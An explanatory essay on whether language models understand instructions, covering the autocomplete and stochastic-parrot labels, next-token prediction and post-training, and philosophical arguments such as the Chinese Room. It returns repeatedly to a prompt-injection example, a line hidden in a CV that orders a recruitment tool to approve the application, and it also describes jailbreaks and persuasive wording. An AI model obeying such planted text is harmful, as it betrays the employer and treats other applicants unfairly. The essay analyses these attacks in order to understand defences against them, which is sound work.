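# Do language models understand their instructions? The "autocomplete" debate and what it means for security

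## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published a short description of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C wrote that such a model does not understand a prompt the way a person does and is "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far". Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

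David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, offers this description as part of the reason for a warning about prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants text in material that a model will read, and the text gets the model to do something its user or developer did not ask for. In his example, a firm instructs a language model to score each CV against the requirements of a job, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the system to approve the application. If the system follows that line, the candidate has turned data into a command. Engineers have a dependable fix for SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. David C thinks prompt injection may never have one, because nothing inside the model inherently separates instructions from data.

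That passage makes two claims, that the model does not understand the text as a person would and that it has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The warning depends on the second claim, but a reader could easily conclude that models can be tricked because they do not understand what they read, which is a different argument. This raises the questions of whether language models understand the instructions people give them, and whether either answer would change how secure they are. Answering the first question may not settle the second. A bank clerk who understands every word of a forged letter may still pay out on it, and a padlock can be secure without understanding anything.

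### How an assistant produces a reply

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁) (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the connection strengths so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. Developers run this procedure, called next-token prediction, over text that often amounts to trillions of words. Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign its highest probability to "be".

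The model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token, then the software picks a likely one (often with some randomness), adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, which successive layers revise using information from the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how information about "class" reaches "it". Researchers can read and alter these numbers, so they have evidence besides the model's replies.

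A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example prompts with good responses, which teaches it the form of a conversation. They then train it on rewards based on people's rankings of its answers, which favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. They also train the most advanced models to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. The finished assistant still emits one token at a time, but the token probabilities now depend on which replies earned approval as well as on which words tend to follow which.

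Besides the user's messages, an assistant's input may include the developer's standing instructions, the model's own earlier replies, and whatever its tools have fetched, such as a web page or an email. The model receives all of this as one continuous sequence of tokens. The software inserts role tags, which label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. These tags are also tokens in the sequence. If a model treats text differently depending on its tag, it learned to do so in post-training. In the recruitment tool, the firm's instruction might be under the developer's tag and the CV under a tool's, or the developer may have pasted both into a single message.

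### Injection, jailbreak and persuasive wording

The candidate in the NCSC's example never interacts with the system directly. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker writes something that the system later processes on someone else's behalf. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and OWASP, an organisation that ranks software vulnerabilities, puts the attack first on its list for applications built on language models. David C proposes thinking of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The recruitment tool can approve applications and the candidate cannot, so the candidate tricks the tool into approving theirs.

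A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Suppose the tool's developer had trained it never to screen applicants by religion, and a recruiter found an input that made it do so anyway. The recruiter, who is the user, would be working against the developer. The request would come from the user and carry the user's tag, so the jailbreak wouldn't depend on the system mistaking who is speaking.

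Persuasive wording adds a social cue, such as authority or shared identity, to a request without changing what it asks for. For example, a recruiter might repeat an earlier request but mention being head of the legal department. Researchers measure the effect by comparing compliance rates with and without the cue. The compliance rate is the share of conversations in which the model does what the request asks. Persuasive wording can appear in a jailbreak or in injected text, but it is also common in ordinary email and need not be an attack.

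These differences matter for the argument about understanding because each case requires a different ability. To resist the hidden line in the CV, the tool has to keep track of whose words it is reading. To resist a jailbreak, it has to recognise a request it should refuse, possibly in an unfamiliar form, and keep refusing. In the head of legal case, it has to avoid giving a job title it cannot check more weight than the title deserves. A model might manage one of these and fail at another, so a result about jailbreaks is not necessarily good evidence about injection.

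### Where "autocomplete" and "stochastic parrot" come from

The comparison with autocomplete refers to the phone feature that suggests the next word of a message. Early language models invited the comparison because they worked in a similar way. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, generated text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Dale (2020), in *GPT-3*, recalls that the journalist John Seabrook soon used GPT-2 in an interactive *New Yorker* article about predictive text. GPT-3 followed in June 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger and far more coherent. Dale worried that it tended towards true statements only when the statistics of text happened to favour them.

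The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had the same worry when he spoke of "autocomplete on steroids" in *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, a GZERO Media interview from when GPT-4 was new. He meant that the models analyse relations between words, not between concepts or things in the world. His evidence was a system that had reported Elon Musk's death in a car crash in 2018. Other people had died in Teslas and Musk ran Tesla, so the words were associated. On Marcus's account, the system did not grasp the difference between running the company and owning the car that crashed.

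Bergstrom and West use the label more mildly in *Autocomplete in Overdrive*, a lesson from their online course on language models. They ask the reader to finish a sentence about a horse and a cow going home to the ___. Most people and ChatGPT both supply "barn", they observe, and they conclude that such models are fundamentally autocomplete systems, though vastly more powerful than the one on a phone. They also say that text prediction alone would not simulate conversation so well, and that a further round of training teaches the models what people want to hear. So someone who calls a model autocomplete may be well aware of this post-training. Bergstrom and West want to discourage the belief that the models understand human experience or can reason logically.

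The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which uses it for a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that training text supplies only the forms. People who talk to each other also have intentions and keep track of what the other person believes, and the paper holds that a language model does neither. On this account, readers supply the missing meaning themselves, because they cannot help interpreting fluent text as something someone meant to say.

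*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes experiments on BERT, a model from 2018. BERT came close to human scores on a test of whether a statement fits an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they rebalanced the test to remove these giveaways, BERT's score dropped to roughly the level of guessing.

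*Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) prints an October 2024 interview in which Bender explains what she means by "stochastic parrot". "Parrot" is closer to the verb, meaning to repeat without understanding, than to the bird. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, which is why the output need not match any sentence in the training data. She agrees that a stochastic parrot has no inner life, and she holds that when a model's output is true, it is true by chance. When she and her co-authors wrote the paper that introduced the phrase, in late 2020, people mostly used language models as parts of larger systems, for example to choose the likeliest of several transcriptions of a recording. She recalls that the section behind the phrase felt risky because few people were yet using the models to generate text.

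Critics of the labels mostly accept the description of how the models work but object to the word "just". *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "just autocomplete" implies further claims that are false or at least not obviously true, such as that the models only memorise or cannot cope with unfamiliar material. Millière and Buckner likewise call it a fallacy to infer a trained system's limits from its training task.

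The people who popularized these labels were mainly warning readers not to believe what a model writes. The NCSC's sentence applies much the same description to a different problem, which is how a model responds to instructions in a stranger's text. A description that explains well why models make false statements may or may not explain why they obey an instruction hidden in a CV.

### Three senses of "understanding"

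Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language technology. Fifty-one per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed. The respondents had to decide for themselves what a non-trivial sense was, so some of the disagreement may be about what the phrase means. People use "understand" to mean at least three different things.

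*Experiential understanding* requires conscious experience. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. On this view, understanding the word means connecting it with the sensation, which a model has never had, even if it uses the word correctly.

*Semantic understanding* requires that words have meaning or reference for the system itself. The word "nurse" would have to be about nurses for the model, not only for a person reading the output.

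A system has *functional understanding* of a text when its internal states represent what the text says and guide its behaviour accordingly, across different wordings. The definition includes different wordings because a model can get the right answers by relying on a few giveaway words, as BERT did.

People use the labels to deny different kinds of understanding on this list. Calling a model a "stochastic parrot" mainly denies that it has semantic understanding, and in the interview Bender also rules out experience. Marcus's complaint about Musk and the Tesla concerns functional understanding, since he thinks the lack of understanding shows up as a mistake. Bender's remark about truth by chance also concerns functional understanding, and it would be harder to defend if a model were accurate enough. Competent human readers ordinarily have all three kinds, so the NCSC's statement that a model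 does not understand text in the way a person does is true if any one of them is absent, but the NCSC does not identify which.

The recruitment tool could understand CVs in one of these senses without understanding them in the others. Suppose it scores CVs well, gives the same credit for "I managed twelve nurses" and "twelve nurses reported to me", and keeps its scores the same when the firm rewords its requirements without changing their meaning. If internal states that represent the content of the CVs produce those scores, the tool understands the CVs functionally. It may do so without experiencing anything. And on a theory that ties meaning to contact with the world, "nurse" still means nothing to the tool, because it has only processed the word alongside other words.

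A system might also refer to things without having functional understanding. Some philosophers hold that a word's reference passes from speaker to speaker along a causal chain, and that a model trained on human writing can inherit it. On that view, a much worse tool that scored CVs by how often "nurse" appeared in them might still refer to nurses when it wrote the word. But it would lack functional understanding, since it would give top marks to an applicant who had written five times that they had never been a nurse.

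The hidden line in the CV, which orders approval of the application, has no effect on the nurse-counting tool because it contains nothing that the tool counts. A candidate could cheat that tool by writing "nurse" forty times, but not by telling it what to do. The better tool can be cheated that way. To carry out the order, it has to work out from the words what action is required, and if it can do that however the candidate phrases the order, it has a functional grasp of what the line means. It fails in how it treats the line's source, either losing track of who wrote the line or registering that the candidate did and obeying anyway.

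## What next-token prediction does and does not show

When the NCSC describes a model as "simply predicting the most likely next token", it means a specific calculation. Post-training changes what "most likely" means, and much of the argument about the autocomplete label depends on this change.

### From one token to a whole text

Multiplied together, a model's next-token probabilities give the probability of a whole text:

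P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and each factor is the probability of that token given everything before it. There are typically around 100,000 possible tokens at each step, according to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026).

Any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, so writing token by token does not restrict what a model can write. According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), generating a document this way is statistically equivalent to generating it all at once. The probability of the next token can also depend on which words are likely to follow it. After "For breakfast she ate", the right probability for "an" depends on how likely she is to have eaten an egg or an apple. A model that gets this right has in effect taken account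 of a word it has not yet written.

In training, developers adjust the network to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible:

L = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

With natural logarithms, a token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. On average, the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose that in the training text, a question is followed by more questions nine times in ten and by an answer one time in ten. A base model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will give more questions a probability of 0.9 and an answer a probability of 0.1, because its output is an estimate of what usually comes next in human writing.

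### What rewards change

Post-training gives the model a different objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual version. The rewards come from a separate model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give each answer a score. If one answer scores 4 points more than another, people should prefer it about 98 per cent of the time. Developers then train the language model to maximise

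E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is a whole answer and r is its reward, so the first term is the average reward of the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's probabilities, π, differ from those of the model it started as, π_ref. β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. Developers include the penalty because the rewards are reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared, and because without it the model may end up giving the same few high-reward answers every time.

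The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x) so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this solution, and π_ref is usually a model that developers have already trained on example answers. The toy case below skips that step and starts from the base model, with β set to 1.

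| Continuation | Base probability | Reward | Multiplied by | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| An answer | 0.1 | 4 | 54.6 | 5.46 | 0.86 |

The model used to answer one time in ten and now answers about six times in seven. A larger β penalizes drifting more heavily, so the probability of answering would rise only to 0.45 if β were 2, but would exceed 0.99 if β were 0.5.

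The new model still produces tokens, but its 0.86 probability of answering is not an estimate of how often answers follow questions in human text, which is still one time in ten. The model has become much worse at predicting that text, and its average loss on the choice between answering and asking more questions rises from 0.33 to 1.78.

The NCSC's phrase can therefore mean two things. If "most likely" means most likely according to the model's own probabilities, the description is roughly true of every assistant, but we learn very little from it, because those probabilities could favour any behaviour. If it means most likely in human writing, the description fits a base model but is false of an assistant whose post-training has worked. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls what this training adds "steering".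 In its example, ChatGPT may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word but still give it a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

### From "trained to predict" to "does not understand"

People who argue that language models don't understand usually reason that because developers train a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. They add that prediction takes only a knowledge of which tokens tend to go together, and that understanding takes more. Mitchell and Krakauer report a version in which the missing element is a mental model of the world.

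Millière and Buckner reject the argument's first step, which infers that a model does only what developers trained it to do. They call this the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores later training, which optimises the model for something other than prediction, as in the toy case. It also treats a learning objective as a complete description of the system that learned, which would be a mistake even if models were never post-trained. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly with "are", a network has to connect the verb with "keys" and disregard the nearer word "cabinet". The objective rewards the right verb but does not determine how the network arrives at it. The network might track the grammar of the sentence or use some simpler trick, and finding out which takes experiments on the trained model.

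Some of a language model's limits can be inferred from its design. Proofs in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, show that networks of this kind cannot solve certain problems under given constraints. No comparable proof shows that a next-token predictor cannot understand. The claim that text alone cannot supply meaning depends on a theory of meaning, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right.

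The claim that prediction requires only knowing which tokens go together is also open to challenge. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* gives the example of a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question. To predict the answer accurately, a system would have to work out what the professor would think, which requires reasoning about physics at least as well as the professor does. This is a good reason to doubt that training on prediction limits a model's ability, but a weaker reason to believe that any particular model can reason this well, because the argument concerns a system that predicts the answer correctly, and real models predict imperfectly. The training loss is a sum over very many tokens, most of them much easier to predict than a physicist's reply, so a model can reduce it greatly without learning physics.

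*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) asks why anyone who reduces a model to a next-token predictor should stop there, rather than call it a number cruncher, since all it does is arithmetic on lists of numbers. People who say "just next-token prediction" presumably stop there because training shaped the arithmetic for a purpose, which was to predict tokens. But post-training then shaped the same system to answer questions and give advice. The paper compares this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for children. It contrasts this with WD-40, which people use as a lubricant. The company designed WD-40 to displace water and has left the formula largely alone, so on the paper's view it is still just a water displacer.

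This argument concerns what a model is for. It shows that "question answerer" is a fair description, but not that the system understands the questions, because a product can have a purpose and be bad at it. The example of two models, one trained to discuss baseball and the other to give baking advice, is more useful. Both predict tokens, so that description cannot explain why the baseball model can name pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but cannot describe how to whisk an egg.

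Someone can accept that language models predict the next token without having a low opinion of them. Grzankowski and colleagues quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about what the models do. He also thinks such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems that a model has never seen before.

### Does post-training only add layers to a predictor?

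The journalist Kelsey Piper brought the argument to a wider audience in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), published by The Argument. She was responding to an *Atlantic* article that described AI systems as writing by making statistical guesses about which word is likely to follow another. Piper installed the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed in a question about who was president in 1880. The model continued with an invented history of a president who resigned. When she added a request for iambic pentameter, it treated the request as part of the text and carried on in prose. Claude, given the same task, wrote a clumsy poem about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year.

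The comparison shows what following an instruction adds to continuing a text, but the models differ in size as well as post-training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as Piper acknowledges, so post-training accounts for only part of the difference. She also asks how an assistant can produce deliberately surprising text on request if it can only give the most likely next token. But a good predictor would expect surprising text to follow such a request, so this ability is weaker evidence than it seems.

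A reader commented on the article that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that later training shifts the probabilities while almost all of the information comes from the base model. The formula for the post-training solution gives this some support, because it multiplies probabilities the model already had, so an answer that started at zero would stay at zero. Piper's claim that almost all of the intelligent behaviour comes from the later work therefore looks too strong. But the reader, who wrote that training "shifts the distribution of predictions", doesn't mention that a deliberate shift can make the predictions inaccurate, as it does in the toy case, where the developers want that result.

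Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, addresses the same objection, which he summarises as the view that post-training adds layers to a machine that still basically runs on prediction. His reply, which does not rely on post-training, is that the objection confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Alexander adds that the brain also seems to learn largely by predicting its next sensory input, a theory known as predictive coding. He argues that a person is a predictor at the same level of description as a model, and that a model may also be doing arithmetic at the level where a person is.

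He supports this with research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, into how the model predicts where a line of text breaks. The researchers found that Claude represents its position along the line as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating such curves. Claude is literally predicting the next token here, but its internal process looks more like measuring than recalling which token tends to follow which.

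The comparison with the brain depends on the theory of predictive coding, but the evolutionary example does not. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Kelly reaches a similar conclusion using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. "Next-token prediction" names the problem but gives almost no information about the procedure. Kelly compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain why the river runs where it does.

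I find no good reply to this as an objection to the argument from training.

It still leaves the procedure unknown. The procedure might be arithmetic, grammar, or a count of giveaway words like the one BERT relied on.

### Blockhead and the interpolation claim

A sceptic can argue from how models produce text instead of how they were trained. The simplest version of this argument is that models store human text and play it back. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges and giving the stored reply. Block meant it as a counterexample to the Turing test, under which a machine counts as intelligent if its conversation seems intelligent, because Blockhead would pass just by looking things up.

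Language models are not literally Blockheads. A 100-token exchange with only ten sensible choices at each step could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no network could store them all. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. Block is still right that good conversation alone does not show what produced it, which is one reason researchers look inside the models.

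The stronger sceptical position is that models interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases well when those cases are close to the training data, and become unreliable or fail completely when they are not. Such a model could write sentences nobody had written before and still not understand why its answers were right. The evidence for this position is that small changes to a familiar problem can make models perform much worse. Millière and Buckner give the example of variations on the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, which models able to solve advanced mathematics have got wrong. The study they cite dates from 2023, and newer models may well get that question right. But the errors fit the interpolation claim, since a model that interpolates and has seen the standard puzzle many times would give the standard answer to a puzzle that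 only looks the same.

Researchers can test the claim more cleanly by controlling what a model sees in training. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, models trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. That is hard to explain as blending similar training examples. Results on nested phrases are more mixed. Standard networks failed almost completely when the test sentences nested phrases more deeply than the training sentences did. Later researchers traced some of that failure to quirks in the format of the benchmark's answers, and removing those quirks improved performance significantly.

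The interpolation claim also depends on what counts as close. If problems count as close only when they share most of their wording, the claim is easy to test and false in at least some cases. If they count as close whenever the same general method solves both, a student who applies a textbook method is interpolating too, and the claim no longer distinguishes models from people who understand.

### What the mathematical results add

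Open problems in mathematics are a useful test because a model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, May 2026) reports a result on the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better than a plain one. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the number of pairs growing no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. OpenAI had built the model for general reasoning, not specifically for mathematics.

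Mathematicians who checked the proof published a shorter version with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). A separate team then translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Their version, described in *Beyond the Library* (2026), is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two earlier results without proving them.

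The comments give the interpolation view some support. Most of the tools were already in the literature, and Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He suspects that the list for this proof is fairly short and begins with the advice to look for a counterexample. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, told *Scientific American* (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, 2026) that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new.

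Other comments are harder to reconcile with it. The proof replaces the single number system behind Erdős's grid with a sequence of increasingly complex ones. Will Sawin explains that the most natural generalisation of the grid gives the same bound for any number system, so it gives no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had worked briefly on a counterexample and had thought of increasing the complexity, but found the prospect daunting. Most experts believed the conjecture, and most of the human effort had probably gone into proving it. Arul Shankar notes that the model's chain of thought, which outsiders have seen only in edited form, consists largely of attempts to disprove it. A system that reproduced the usual direction of human writing on the problem would have spent more of its time trying to prove the conjecture.

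Two later papers support the same conclusion. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. In July 2026 a counterexample appeared in three dimensions, though the two-dimensional case is still open. The map sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They report that the announcement credits Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map and a mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao shows that a brief calculation is enough to verify it. By his count, a blind search would have had to satisfy 1,299 equations with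 120 adjustable numbers, so brute force is very unlikely to have found it.

In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs. The result is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

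Together these results rule out playback as a general account of what models do. They also make the interpolation claim hard to defend, at least for mathematics. Even if the models combined existing methods, as the claim's defenders can argue, most mathematicians do the same, and nobody takes that as a sign that they do not understand the problem. The claim is stronger on reliability. Wood points out that one published success leaves out the times an AI system claimed a proof and was wrong. Skill at proofs also reveals little about the recruitment tool, because a model that can disprove a conjecture of Erdős might still lose track of whether the employer or the candidate wrote a particular line.

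### What the description does establish

"Next-token prediction" correctly describes how a language model produces all its output, including actions, since software around the model can treat certain tokens as commands and carry them out. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In the recruitment tool, the score for a CV and the command that approves an application would both be strings of tokens. The model would compute their probabilities from everything in its input, including the candidate's hidden line, so that line can affect the command whether or not the model understands the CV.

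The description also explains some of the models' habits. Kelly, who thinks it incomplete, credits it with predicting that models will sometimes prefer a likely continuation to an accurate one, and that they will do worse on tasks that are rare in their training text. The post-training formula suggests why such habits can persist after later training. In the toy case, a reward of 4 raised an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.86. The same reward would raise a probability of 0.001 to only about 0.05, and reaching 0.86 would take a reward of about 8.7. If human writing seldom shows someone reading a plainly worded order and treating it as mere information, developers may need a correspondingly larger reward to train a recruitment tool to do so.

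## Whether an instruction can mean anything to a model

If words mean nothing to a language model, the hidden line in the CV is just a string of tokens that triggers an approval, not an order to the recruitment tool. Several philosophers and linguists deny that language models have semantic understanding, but they disagree about whether lacking it would make a system behave differently. That disagreement matters for security.

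### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) presents the best-known argument, which responded to a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although the story does not say so. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

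Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. He doesn't know that the first batch is background knowledge about restaurants, the second is a story, and the third is questions about the story, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Once the rules are good enough, his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers", yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running those rules as its program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

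Critics at Berkeley gave what is known as the systems reply: the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Since he still would not understand Chinese, neither would the system, which would now be just a part of him. This step is weak, because part of a person can do things that the person cannot. Someone's visual system works out how far away a ball is, even if the person could never do the calculation. But Searle also objected, correctly, that his critics' only evidence that the system understands is its behaviour, and whether behaviour is good enough evidence is the point in dispute. The systems reply therefore shows a gap in his argument but does not show that anything in the room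 understands.

Other critics proposed a computer that controlled a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replies that some of the man's symbols would then come from the camera and others would move the robot's arms, but the man would not know either fact. Another proposal was a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replies that the man could do the same job by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle agrees that people would credit a robot with a mind if it combined all these features and behaved just like a human, but he thinks they should stop doing so if they learned that a program explained its behaviour.

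Searle's water pipes example is also his answer to neural networks. Havlík (2023) argues in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* that the success of these networks is empirical evidence against Searle, who had thought abilities such as recognising a face were specifically biological. Their success counts against Searle's expectations about computers, but not against his Chinese room argument, which assumes perfect performance from the start.

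Some critics point out that we judge other people's understanding only by their behaviour. Searle replies that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. He thinks brains are machines, and he accepts that people may one day build devices with whatever causal powers let the brain understand. He also accepts that Martians made of different stuff might understand things. He denies only that having the right program is enough for understanding.

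### Grounding and the octopus

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) addresses how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. Harnad compares the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts, but Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language.

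Harnad's solution starts with the senses. A system would first learn to tell horses from donkeys by the shapes they project onto its sensors, and would attach the name "horse" to that ability. It could then learn other words from descriptions. If it can also recognize stripes, it can learn "zebra" by being told that a zebra is a striped horse. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning to sort things this way. A network trained only on text still has the problem he described, since it can connect "horse" only to other words. Many assistants now accept images, which might help with "horse", but it is harder to say what picture would ground "approve".

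In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and intentions. The relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding e means recovering i. An expression also has a conventional meaning, s, which stays the same whenever people use it. A listener gets s from the words, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to work out i. They argue that a system trained purely to predict text has no way to learn s or i, because text contains only e.

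They illustrate this with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. It later cuts the cable and answers one islander, A, in place of the other, B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B often responded that way to similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks. A asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus has nothing useful to send. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

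Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, whereas Bender and Koller think a system trained only on text would eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding. Their position is therefore easier to refute, and later models provide some evidence against it. Current assistants can give sensible advice about bears, and one model has disproved a conjecture that most experts believed.

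Defenders can answer that these models had more than text to learn from. Bender and Koller say their argument does not cover systems trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled, for example by whether one follows from the other. Post-training arguably goes further, because people rate answers partly by whether they did what the user wanted. Ordinary text can also contain some of what the octopus lacked. Bender and Koller concede that tests in public computer code, which state what a program should output, would give a learner partial grounding, although they think a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise those tests. The octopus is therefore a poor comparison for an assistant, whatever it shows about learning from text alone.

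### Statistics and missing context

A model might carry information about meaning without using it. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, proposes that a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain what it does. She calls this the Functioning Criterion and thinks language models probably fail it. Her alternative, the Statistical Hypothesis, is that models respond only to patterns in where words occur. Because people use words meaningfully, those patterns correlate closely with meaning, which makes the output look meaningful.

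One of Titus's examples is a well-known psychology experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia found the same mistake in simple models that represent each word as a list of numbers, and suggested that human judgement may work in a similar way. Titus's simpler explanation is that descriptions like Linda's often occur near the word "feminist". She gives a similar account of GPT-3's summaries. Writers tend to put important points at the start of paragraphs or after phrases such as "I will argue that", and a model can learn to use these cues without following the argument.

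Her explanation is convincing for the simple models, but the Statistical Hypothesis is harder to test on newer ones because it is unclear what would count against it. There are no statistics on what follows a sentence that nobody has written before, so a model has to generalise from other sentences. The more closely its generalisations follow meaning, the less the hypothesis differs from the claim that the model understands.

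Titus accepts that experiments could separate the two. Researchers could alter an internal state that seems to carry a certain meaning and check whether the behaviour changes to match. They would also have to show that word statistics do not explain the change equally well. One such experiment on BERT did not persuade her, partly because its developers had trained that version on hand-labelled examples of the structure the researchers later found. Her criterion is close to functional understanding, so evidence about models' internal states is relevant to both.

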